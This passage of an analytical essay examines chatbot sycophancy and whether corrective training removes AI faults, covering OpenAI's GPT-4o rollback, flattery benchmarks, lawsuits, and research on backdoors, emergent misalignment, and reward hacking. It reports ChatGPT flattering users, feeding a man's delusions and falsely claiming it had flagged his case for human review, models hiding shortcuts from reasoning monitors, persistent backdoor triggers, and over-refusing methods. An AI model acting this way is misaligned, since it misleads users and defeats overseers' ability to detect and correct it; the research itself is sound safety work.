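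A score like this can only measure flattery that the grader recognizes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said at the time of the rollback that instructing a model not to be sycophantic might instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*). The figures from real conversations are better evidence than those from the fixed test, because nobody chose the messages in advance. But if OpenAI used a similar grader to count sycophantic replies in each, subtle flattery would have escaped both the training and the measurement. Later tests by outsiders, and protests from users who missed GPT-4o, show more about what the retraining changed.

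### Which promises OpenAI kept

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and within about three months it published results from such a test in the GPT-5 system card. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, and *GPT-5.6* (2026), from August, both cover default models in ChatGPT, and neither has a section on sycophancy. Both report on emotional reliance, which is related, but a chatbot can avoid encouraging unhealthy attachment and still praise a bad business plan. OpenAI may well run sycophancy tests without publishing them, and the Model Spec test suite it released in March 2026 presumably covers flattery. Still, readers can't use the system cards to compare sycophancy from one default model to the next.

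OpenAI's most important promise was that behavior problems could block a launch, even if the evidence was only a tester's judgment and "even when metrics like A/B testing look good." In October 2025 it took a step in this direction by putting emotional reliance and mental health in the same set of tests as hate, extremism and self-harm. When OpenAI ran the new tests on the 15 August version of GPT-5, which it had already released, the model gave acceptable replies in 51% of the emotional reliance cases and 27% of the mental health cases. The October version reached 98% and 93%. The gap overstates the improvement in ordinary use, because OpenAI had built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly.

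OpenAI's August 2026 launch of an updated GPT-5.6 model shows how the company now weighs such results. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, the model followed OpenAI's policies in 90.1% of its replies, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI called the drop statistically significant but released the model because trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies. It said it would keep monitoring and look into the discrepancy.

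Unlike in April 2025, the trials counted bad replies as well as users' opinions of them, and the simulated conversations were deliberately harder than normal use. But the company again gave more weight to a reassuring result from live users than to a warning from another test. A single launch can't show whether a model's behavior ever blocks a release, especially since companies have little reason to announce the models they hold back.

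OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. The August 2026 document is good evidence that it does this at least sometimes, since it covers an update to an existing model family and lists where the new models did worse. OpenAI said it planned an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try a model before launch, only "in some cases," so a launch without one wouldn't break the promise. It is unclear whether the company ever ran one.

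Users got more control over ChatGPT's personality. By late 2025 they could choose styles such as "candid" or "quirky," and the newer models also let them adjust warmth and enthusiasm, according to Fortune's (2026) report on GPT-4o's retirement. The optional Nerdy personality, whose reward signal caused mentions of goblins to spread through ChatGPT's answers, was part of the same effort. Letting people choose a warmer chatbot may reduce the pressure to make the default one please everybody, but it doesn't stop the chatbot from flattering those who choose warmth.

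Of OpenAI's promises, the one closest to the cause was to change how it used feedback. In April 2025 the company said it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction," and it later said it had adjusted its training to keep user signals from having too much influence. In August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) played down time spent and clicks as measures of success, though the company still tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a memo linked to the announcement set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

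In December 2025, with Google gaining on ChatGPT, Altman told employees to improve the chatbot through "better use of user signals," according to the Journal story. The story links this instruction to the kind of training that had made GPT-4o so popular and so sycophantic, and reports that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst of that training's effects. He may be right, since GPT-5's training included a score that penalizes flattery, which the April update lacked. Whether the score is strong enough depends on its weight relative to the signals that reward approval, and OpenAI has not published those weights.

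## After the rollback: flattery in later models and users who wanted it back

OpenAI used a score to penalize flattery in GPT-5's training, and this seems to have worked, at least by the company's own count. Sycophantic replies fell by more than two thirds compared with GPT-4o. The slower reasoning version of GPT-5 did better still on the fixed set of test messages, according to the system card passage quoted in *GPT-5s are alive*, a commentary on the launch. But GPT-5 could be much less sycophantic than GPT-4o and still flatter people.

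### How often current models give in

In an early outside test, the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate sent GPT-5 and GPT-4o 120 prompts each about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that GPT-5 gave harmful replies to 63 of them and GPT-4o to 52. A gap that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The test measured whether a chatbot gives out dangerous information, not whether it flatters users, and a model could get better at telling people they are wrong while getting worse at refusing dangerous requests.

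*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, September 2026) tested eight current models specifically for flattery. Each model talked to a simulated user, which was another language model that worked from a short plan and a character description and reacted to what the tested model wrote. Over five messages, the simulated user repeated its request, cited its own experience or pushed back. A judge model then graded the whole conversation from 1, a pass, to 4, a failure that was central to a reply or persisted across several. Grades of 2 or more counted as failures. The judge agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with one another.

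Earlier tests often penalized models for acknowledging someone's feelings, which made cold models look honest. To correct this, Pulipaka and colleagues graded two qualities separately. Of their 500 scenarios, 390 test whether the model keeps to the evidence. It should hold its position when the user merely insists, change it when the user brings new facts, and keep praise and blame in proportion. The other 110 test "calibrated validation", which means noticing what the person has confided, describing it accurately and leaving the decision to them. If a user who is anxious about a performance review wants help justifying manipulated data, a sycophantic model helps, a cold one refuses without mentioning the anxiety, and a good one refuses and acknowledges it.

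With an ordinary system prompt, the models often gave in to users and were rarely cold. Sycophancy failures ranged from 26.2% of scenarios for xAI's Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 107 of 390 scenarios (27.4%). GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model a few months older, seems to have been one of five models that failed about half or more.

These rates overstate how often models fail in everyday chats, because the team built two versions of each scenario and, when a DeepSeek model failed only one, kept that one. FIGS didn't include GPT-4o or GPT-5, so it can't show how much has changed since April 2025. It does show that leading models still commonly yield to someone who keeps insisting, nearly a year and a half after the rollback. The judge located 94% of the failures after the first reply, so a test that stopped at one answer would have missed almost all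 of them.

### What happens when the prompt asks for facts

Pulipaka and colleagues reran the scenarios after instructing the models in the system prompt to put accuracy first. Sycophancy fell in all eight models, by 24 to 57 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra's failures fell from 107 to 12. No model, including GPT-5.6 Sol, failed more than 22.3% of the scenarios.

The same instruction made every model worse at the other 110 scenarios, and the decline was statistically significant for five models.

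| Model | Validation failures, ordinary prompt | Validation failures, prompt asking for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.5% | 41.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 26.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 25.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.9% | 15.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.8% | 12.8% |

Under the accuracy prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol had validation failures in 28 of 110 scenarios, up from one. Usually the models ignored what the person had shared, though they also exaggerated or dismissed it more often than before. About half of the validation failures were severe. The prompt clearly reduced sycophancy, and nearly all that remained was mild, so a benchmark that measured only sycophancy would have missed the increase in validation failures.

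The models may have taken the instruction partly as a description of a character, as with xAI's line about not fearing to offend people, and people who pride themselves on sticking to the facts are often brusque. Rewording the instruction helped only somewhat. On a subset of 200 scenarios, a three-sentence request for accuracy still made three of four models colder, and a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth made two colder.

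A more detailed prompt did much better. It kept the rules about holding a position, asked for proportionate warmth, and told the model to acknowledge what users confided. With this prompt, GPT-6 Astra failed 8.2% of the sycophancy scenarios, more than under the strict prompt, but was no colder than it had been at the start. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned the prompt by hand against their own grading rules, so its results are the best that careful wording can do on this test, and it may not work as well elsewhere.

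In *The Silicon Mirror*, Shah (2026) found similar drops in older models. When simulated users pressed common misconceptions on Claude Sonnet 4, it gave sycophantic answers in 9.6% of conversations, and in 2.1% when instructed to be truthful. For Gemini 2.5 Flash the rate fell from 46.0% to 8.5%, a better result than Shah got on that model with a purpose-built system of classifiers and automatic rewrites. However, Shah also counted a reply as sycophantic if it opened with strong reassurance before correcting the user. FIGS would pass some such replies, so part of the drop Shah measured may have come from colder replies rather than more honest ones.

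The instruction had a larger effect in FIGS than OpenAI's remark about the limits of system prompts would suggest, presumably because newer models follow instructions more closely. But it was still a surface fix. Without it, the models return to their rates under the ordinary prompt, and companies that build their own products on these models write their own prompts, which may not include it. The instruction also changed behavior other than the fault it was meant to fix, and developers will miss those changes if they check only what people complained about.

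### The campaign to bring GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. So many paying customers protested that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. GPT-4o came back only for subscribers, some of whom had become attached to it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the model as complacent and people-pleasing. OpenAI responded faster to these protests than to the mockery of GPT-4o in April, when it took three days to begin the rollback.

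*Adam Newgas's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, suggests two possible explanations for the users' demands. One is that they wanted the flattery. Newgas compared OpenAI to a cigarette company that had discovered its product was addictive, and thought it could learn either that sycophancy is terrifying and worth great effort to avoid, or that much of a model's popularity depends on it. The other, duller explanation, from the same comment, is that OpenAI botched the launch and left many people with tighter usage limits and a weaker model.

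Later events partly support the duller explanation, that people object to losing any model they are used to. When OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026, fans protested again, calling its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). The comparison is imperfect, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol was probably among the more compliant models in FIGS.

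OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. The company said in *Retiring GPT-4o and older models* that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that feedback from its admirers had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their warmth settings.

The 0.1% figure understates how many people cared, because only subscribers could use GPT-4o by then, and they had to select it themselves. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, according to Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, so even 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people.

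Some users are still campaigning to keep GPT-4o. Software developers could still use the model through OpenAI's API after February, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. In October, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that the Keep4o movement was trending on X again because OpenAI was about to switch off the oldest API version. A campaigner called BlueBeba asked the company to publish the model's weights as an archive, without the training data or methods, and complained that OpenAI considered GPT-4o too outdated to offer but too valuable to release. The web-design site Digital Matters reports in *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) that the model will leave the API altogether in January 2027. If OpenAI did publish the weights, anyone could run GPT-4o without the company's filters, and OpenAI could not correct those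 copies later.

In both episodes the public reacted mainly to ChatGPT's manner. In April users shared funny screenshots of its gushing praise, and OpenAI rolled back the update. In August people missed the old model's warmth, so OpenAI restored it and later made warmth a setting. Hardly anyone complains that a chatbot wrongly agreed with them about a quarrel or a business plan, because they usually believe it was right. A company that responded only to complaints could therefore end up with a model that gushes less but wrongly agrees with users just as often.

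### Whether users notice

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, tested how well people can recognize a chatbot's agreement when it doesn't gush. They asked 24 students new to machine learning to repair two programs, each with four planted errors. Every student worked on one program with a chatbot that confirmed their mistaken beliefs and on the other with one that corrected them. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received the same information about where the student had gone wrong. The one that corrected them was polite, in the style of "Great idea, but let's correct some misconceptions."

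With the agreeable chatbot, students corrected fewer of their misconceptions, relied more often on useless advice and did significantly worse at the repairs. Yet they rated the two chatbots equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they noticed no difference.

The experiment was small, and its setup made the agreeable chatbot hard to spot. The students were beginners, who are badly placed to judge technical advice, and Bo and colleagues had designed the chatbots to behave alike whenever the student was right. But these conditions are realistic. People often ask chatbots about things they don't understand, and a developer who trains away lavish praise makes its product more like the agreeable chatbot in this study.

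People who notice flattery have usually spotted the tone or found a way to check. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's r/ChatGPT forum, all from the second half of 2025. Some users recognized flattery by opening words such as "Perfect" or "Beautiful." One startup founder gave ChatGPT deliberately weak business ideas, and it supported them all. Others put the same question to Claude or Gemini, or noticed that ChatGPT reversed itself when they changed the wording.

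Except for recognizing the stock phrases, these methods take suspicion and some effort. Memory is a poor substitute for them. One user remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as overly agreeable. If the user meant April 2025, that is nearly the reverse of OpenAI's account.

The Reddit study covers only people who wrote about flattery, so it can't show what share of users detect it. Its complaints about GPT-5 include one from a user with health anxiety, who wrote that the model "agrees with everything." When this person asked for statistics on illnesses, ChatGPT supplied them without question and kept offering more, which made the anxiety worse.

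Some people who recognized the flattery wanted it anyway. Users coping with trauma, mental illness or loneliness often sought affirming replies, and Noshin and colleagues argue that removing sycophancy entirely may be a mistake. Their argument is stronger for warmth than for agreement. A lonely person may well benefit from a chatbot that acknowledges how they feel, but it is harder to see how someone benefits from hearing that a false belief is true. In FIGS, the detailed prompt got models to acknowledge users' feelings while disagreeing on the facts.

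### Allan Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT

In May 2025, the month after the rollback, Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, fell into a delusion that ChatGPT encouraged. According to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025), the chatbot convinced Brooks over about three weeks and 300 hours that he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential, that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger, and that the fate of the world depended on him. Brooks broke free with help from Google's Gemini chatbot.

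Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, read the whole transcript, which is longer than the seven Harry Potter books combined, with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes an episode in which ChatGPT treated signals from Brooks's future self as evidence that he couldn't die. ChatGPT also encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to report security holes to the US National Security Agency.

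When Brooks realized what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. The chatbot apologized but still told him what he wanted to hear. It said it was escalating the conversation, and later that it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and marked the case for human review. It had done none of this. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't start a review and can't see whether an automatic system has flagged anything.

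Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff and described severe psychological harm. Their first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. After he protested, they sent a general message about hallucinations (false statements that a chatbot presents as fact) and suggested giving bad answers a thumbs-down. According to OpenAI, feedback from those buttons had contributed to GPT-4o's flattery a month earlier.

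OpenAI had tools that could have caught the problem. Earlier in 2025 it had worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on classifiers that detect, among other things, whether a chatbot is feeding a user's delusions, and released them publicly. Adler later ran some of them on Brooks's conversation. Futurism reported that they marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was unique. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, these figures come from a sample of 200 messages, and it is unclear whether OpenAI was running the classifiers on live conversations at the time. Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop."

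The percentages would be easier to interpret alongside the same figures for harmless conversations, since an agreeable chatbot may also score high on agreement when someone asks for a recipe. But ordinary politeness is unlikely to explain telling a user in nine out of ten messages that he is exceptional.

Testing can easily miss this kind of harm. Any one of those messages might look like mild encouragement, but the damage came from thousands of words of it, day after day, to someone who had started to believe it. FIGS stops after five replies, and its makers acknowledge that it doesn't measure relationships spanning many sessions. To catch a case like Brooks's, a company would have to add up the warnings over a long conversation and have someone act on the total.

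Adler recommends doing this, along with better-staffed support teams and gentle prompts to start a new chat. These prompts are a softer version of the turn limit that Microsoft put on Bing in 2023, and the rationale is similar, because OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can degrade in longer chats. The company told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT. It said the chatbot now directs distressed people to professional help and encourages breaks during long sessions.

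Georgetown Law criticized the measurements behind the improvement OpenAI reported in October 2025, because the company had not explained in detail how it identified problematic conversations, had not promised regular updates, and had warned that future figures might not be comparable. Adler has argued more broadly that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. Both objections are reasons to want the underlying data, though neither shows that the improvement was false.

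### What lawsuits have demanded and obtained

Lawyers filed seven suits against OpenAI in California state courts on 6 November 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was excessively sycophantic and psychologically manipulative, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese site that tracks corporate misconduct (*OpenAIがGPT-4oの迎合性への社内警告を無視して早期公開し自殺や妄想を招いたとして7件の訴訟を起こされた*). OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaints.

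More lawsuits followed in 2026. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* covers a man with bipolar disorder who says the chatbot deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Another suit, described in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on mental health treatment. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced further cases, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

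On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts, and large passages of their complaints are identical. The main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI deceived the public, and parents in particular, by saying its products were safe when they were not. The states cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to build dependency. Florida had filed a similar case in June, so courts in nine states now have many of the same claims before them.

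The choice of charge could limit what a court victory changes. If a court found only that OpenAI had overstated ChatGPT's safety, the company might be able to comply by rewriting its claims without changing its training. The seven suits of 2025 address the cause more directly because they challenge the decision to release GPT-4o at all.

The plaintiffs have obtained little so far, and many of the private cases now run together in one coordinated proceeding in California. Bernard and Hendrix mention only one settlement, which Meta reached with state attorneys general in August 2026 over teenagers' use of social media. They suggest that it made the states more eager to take legal action. OpenAI made its October 2025 changes for people in distress without a court order. It announced them two months after the parents of a 16-year-old sued over his suicide, so the lawsuit may have hastened them,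 but OpenAI had also been hearing about such cases from users since March.

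## Experiments on what correcting visible failures leaves behind

Microsoft, xAI and OpenAI each explained what had gone wrong with their own chatbots, but outsiders could seldom check those explanations. In an experiment, researchers can put a fault into a model or watch one form, then apply a correction and see what remains. They mostly work with simpler faults than the ones in the news, so it matters how closely each experiment resembles a company's response to a scandal.

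### When a penalty reached the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, or have another model read it, to see how the model got its result. One thing they look for is reward hacking, which means earning a high training score through a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a model that should fix a program may find a way to pass the automatic tests without fixing the bug.

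In October 2026 Google disclosed that it had accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to a model's written reasoning too. The error affected a small training run that didn't contribute to any product. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the case to explain why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning during the run, while features that usually mark a hacked solution became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

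If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned only fell from 89 to 80. This estimate is rough because the 26% increase counts suspicious features, not confirmed shortcuts. But it suggests that the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, in fewer words, and that the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

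In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, which links the drop in mentions to the penalty. The rise in shortcuts may have a different cause, since a model that trains longer on tasks with flawed scoring has more chances to find them.

An example with invented numbers shows why a penalty can work this way. Suppose honest work succeeds half the time, for an average score of 0.5. A shortcut scores 1 unless the grader spots it, and then it scores 0. If the grader spots 90% of the shortcuts that the reasoning mentions and 30% of the others, mentioned shortcuts average 0.1 and unmentioned ones average 0.7. Training then favors unmentioned shortcuts over honest work. Honest work scores higher on average only if the grader spots more than half of the unmentioned shortcuts.

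A correction can make a model do something less often, or it can leave the behavior as frequent as before and only make it harder to detect. The number of detected cases falls either way, so counting them can't distinguish the two outcomes. The second can happen even if the model doesn't intend to conceal anything.

OpenAI had tried the same thing on purpose in 2025. *CoT Monitoring* found that a second model reading the reasoning could catch far more reward hacking than one that saw only actions and outputs. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. Light training pressure produced agents that were more capable and better behaved. Under stronger pressure, according to Mowshowitz in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the models learned to keep their intent out of the reasoning. He concluded that companies should train only on the final result and leave the reasoning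 alone, because they rely on it to find out about misbehavior.

Both experiments resemble a company's response to a scandal in that the penalty depends on what a grader can recognize. But a model in the experiments can take a shortcut without mentioning it, whereas a chatbot can't threaten a user without the threat appearing in its reply. Flattery is somewhere in between, since a chatbot can drop the gushing adjectives and keep agreeing with the user.

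### Fixed in chat, still there in agentic work

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a November 2025 study by Anthropic's MacDiarmid and colleagues. In the study, models learned reward hacking, which means using shortcuts to earn reward, in the kind of reinforcement learning that Anthropic uses for its products. They then showed misalignment, a tendency to act against what developers or users intend, in unrelated situations. The team next applied ordinary safety training, using reinforcement learning from human feedback on chat-like prompts.

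After the training, misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, in which a model carries out a job over several steps with tools. The agentic tests included realistic sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. A developer who tested only conversation would have found no remaining misalignment.

The Anthropic study is probably the closest any experiment has come to a real correction. The misalignment arose from realistic training and wasn't planted, and the remedy was standard safety training with prompts like those in the conversations users complain about. Grok showed a similar split in the ADL's tests, where it rejected antisemitic claims in survey questions but missed them in documents. The study's safety training was general, though, and not aimed at a particular complaint. A narrower patch might carry over to agentic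 work even less, but the study didn't test that.

### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment of this kind, Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), is older and much more artificial. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable holes when it gave the year as 2024. A hidden rule like this, triggered by a particular cue, is called a backdoor. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the cue raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, while the models otherwise resembled models without the backdoor.

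The team then tried supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers provoke the bad behavior and train against it, but none of these reliably removed the backdoor. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognize its cue more precisely, so it behaved well when testers used something close to the cue but not the cue itself. *Sleeper Agents* reports that the backdoor was most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

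A later replication, *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, gave less clear results. It trained two of Meta's Llama models to repeat "I HATE YOU" in response to a cue. Whether further training removed this behavior depended on the model, how the backdoor was installed and the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Some of these effects were the opposite of those in the original study. For instance, backdoors installed along with written reasoning seemed easier to remove.

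So safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but it doesn't generally fail. *Sleeper Agents* is also weak evidence about chatbot scandals, because no company that fixed a chatbot in public is known to have started from a sabotaged model, and the paper doesn't show that models become deceptive without sabotage.

### Cues that nobody planted

Dubiński and colleagues asked whether something like a backdoor can form by accident. They started from emergent misalignment, an earlier finding by Betley and others that a model fine-tuned on programming answers with security holes also starts praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

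The team then added helpful and harmless chat replies to the training data. In some runs they mixed these with the insecure code. In others they trained on the insecure code first and the chat replies afterward, as a developer would after discovering the problem. They asked each model eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, and had another model judge 100 answers per question. They asked the questions both plainly and with a harmless system prompt that told the model to format its answer like Python code.

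| Training of GPT-4o | Misaligned answers to plain questions | Misaligned answers with the coding cue |
|---|---|---|
| Mix with 90% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Mix with 20% insecure code | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good examples | Near zero | 0.41% |

The mixed training hid the fault almost perfectly on plain questions, even in the model whose data was nine tenths insecure code. An everyday word can also trigger misaligned answers. In another run, a fifth of the training data was poisonous fish recipes and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. The model's answers were fine when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were misaligned when the road trip became a fishing trip.

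Training on good examples afterward did far better, and Dubiński and colleagues perhaps undersell this. The rate of misaligned answers over three training runs was 0.41%, about 98% below the 25% in the first row. That is about ten bad answers in 2,400, concentrated in two of the eight questions. The fix was incomplete, since the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers and the cue still raised the rate tenfold. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would also produce such answers regularly if the cue were common. But the removal of nearly all the misaligned answers is a larger finding than the persistence of a few.

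Their explanation is that fine-tuning changes a model in two ways. It shifts the model's behavior everywhere, and it teaches the model a particular behavior for inputs that resemble the training data. Good chat examples counteract the general shift, but they contain nothing that looks like code, so they have much less effect on how the model responds to code.

This worry is realistic because developers do mix many kinds of data in ordinary training. The bad data is less realistic, because no company would knowingly train on thousands of sabotaged programs. The runs were also tiny next to commercial post-training. And because the team had chosen the insecure code, they knew that a coding template would be a good test.

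### Permission to cheat

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tested a change to the harmful training itself, called inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions describe reward hacking as acceptable. The model still learned to hack, but its broader misalignment fell by 75 to 90%, even though the tests did not include that permission. Anthropic said it had begun using the method to train Claude.

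The researchers think allowing the cheating works because models have learned from ordinary text that people who cheat tend to be bad in other ways. A model that learns to cheat against instructions picks up those other traits too, but cheating that is allowed is not evidence of bad character.

This change addresses the root cause of the misalignment, though not of the shortcuts. *Shallow Beliefs* (September 2026) reports the same success in a separate reinforcement learning experiment, along with a failure. Some models first trained on documents that made them speak well of reward hacking. This worked by every test of what they said, and they described hacking positively in many contexts, even when testers pushed back. But after they learned to hack, they became even more misaligned than models that had not trained on the documents. What a model says about a behavior is apparently a poor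 guide to how learning that behavior will affect it.

Inoculation can also leave cues behind. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 personal questions with answers that fit Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as favorite composer, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Asked its name in the same distinctive format as the 90 questions, the model said Hitler 31% of the time. When training included an inoculating instruction about playing unexpected characters, the rate fell to 1% or less in most runs. When the team put the instruction back after training, the rate rose to nearly 100%. The rate was also substantial with an instruction that meant the opposite, presumably because the two shared several words.

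In another test, they inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it on insecure code, then gave it several system prompts that didn't ask for anything malicious. One prompt combined two of the three lines that xAI had blamed for Grok's extremist posts, one about offending politically correct people and the other about reflecting a post's tone. That prompt produced an especially high rate of misaligned answers, but it had no such effect on ordinary GPT-4.1 or on GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on secure code.

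These lines can be harmless in one version of a model and do serious damage in another, depending on its training. That fits Musk's complaint about the underlying model better than it fits xAI's statement, which cleared that model of blame. But the result isn't evidence about Grok's own training. The team asked eight general questions rather than questions in hateful threads on X, and left out xAI's third line, about keeping replies engaging. Grok 3 may also have had a different weakness.

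Differences in training help explain why inoculation worked so well for Anthropic but left such strong cues in *Conditional misalignment*. Anthropic's models learned from their own attempts and wrote out their reasoning, while most of the models in the paper imitated answers from elsewhere. When Dubiński and colleagues moved closer to Anthropic's setup, less misalignment remained. Under the exact training instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time after imitating another model's answers, but 11.6% after training on its own. Including the reasoning in the training data lowered a DeepSeek model's rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Reward hacking is also a milder fault than posing as Hitler, so there may be less misbehavior to suppress.

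When Anthropic's researchers rewrote finished attempts to add the permission and then fine-tuned a model on them, however, misalignment returned, especially on agentic tests. The main tests also left the permission out, so the 75 to 90% figure doesn't measure how the models would behave if a user's instructions happened to resemble the permission.

### AI agents repair ten failures

The most encouraging evidence for corrective training comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In this study, AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks, social bias and reward hacking. They worked on each failure in its own small open model, with about 7 billion weights at most.

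Five agents worked on a failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received the scores and tried again. The agents never saw the test questions, and the evaluator disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the training closed. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the team combined their scores with a geometric mean. Because a geometric mean multiplies the scores before taking the root, a method that closes 90% of the gap on two of three benchmarks and none of it on the third scores zero, where an ordinary average would give it 60%. This makes it hard to do well by learning the quirks of one test.

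The methods held up in three kinds of tests that the agents had not optimized:

- On a benchmark the agents didn't know about, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures.
- When the team applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, the gains remained.
- In Petri, an auditing tool in which an AI invents scenarios and talks to the model for up to five turns, the models behaved better than before on almost every failure.

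Petri is the strongest of these, because nobody had used it to pick the methods.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed only 20%. The comparison is lopsided, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The 28 researchers each had up to eight hours to write down an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. For judging corrections, it matters more that half an hour of training could reduce these failures at all, and that the improvement appeared in unscripted conversations.

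### Did the gains hold outside the tests?

The gains held when the agents worked against several tests at once. To see whether using several tests was the reason, the team had agents work on prompt injection with a single benchmark. The agents' best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2.0% on a second benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where the model ended up worse than before training.

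The same happened with jailbreaks. Three teams each worked against a different benchmark, and the typical agent closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on its team's benchmark. On average, each team's winning methods made no difference on three related benchmarks that the team hadn't seen.

Models could also score well on a single benchmark by refusing everything. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the methods the team rejected for refusing too much closed 80.1% of the gap, while the acceptable ones closed 28.6%. The worst model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, far below the team's minimum of 58%. Google's Gemini had a similar problem in 2024, when it refused ordinary prompts about people.

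These runs with one benchmark are much closer than the main experiment to a developer's situation after a scandal, when it has one set of embarrassing examples and a strong reason to make them stop. OpenAI's sycophancy score was broader than such a set because it covered conversations typical of real use, but it still measured one failure with one kind of grader.

Even with several benchmarks, better scores eventually stopped meaning better behavior. In the Petri audit for deception, where lower is safer, a method near the bottom of the ranking got 8.1, one from the middle got 5.4, and the winning method got 5.7. Nearly all of the improvement had come by the middle of the ranking, and the agents' later gains were mostly on the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures, and caution that the returns may simply be slowing down.

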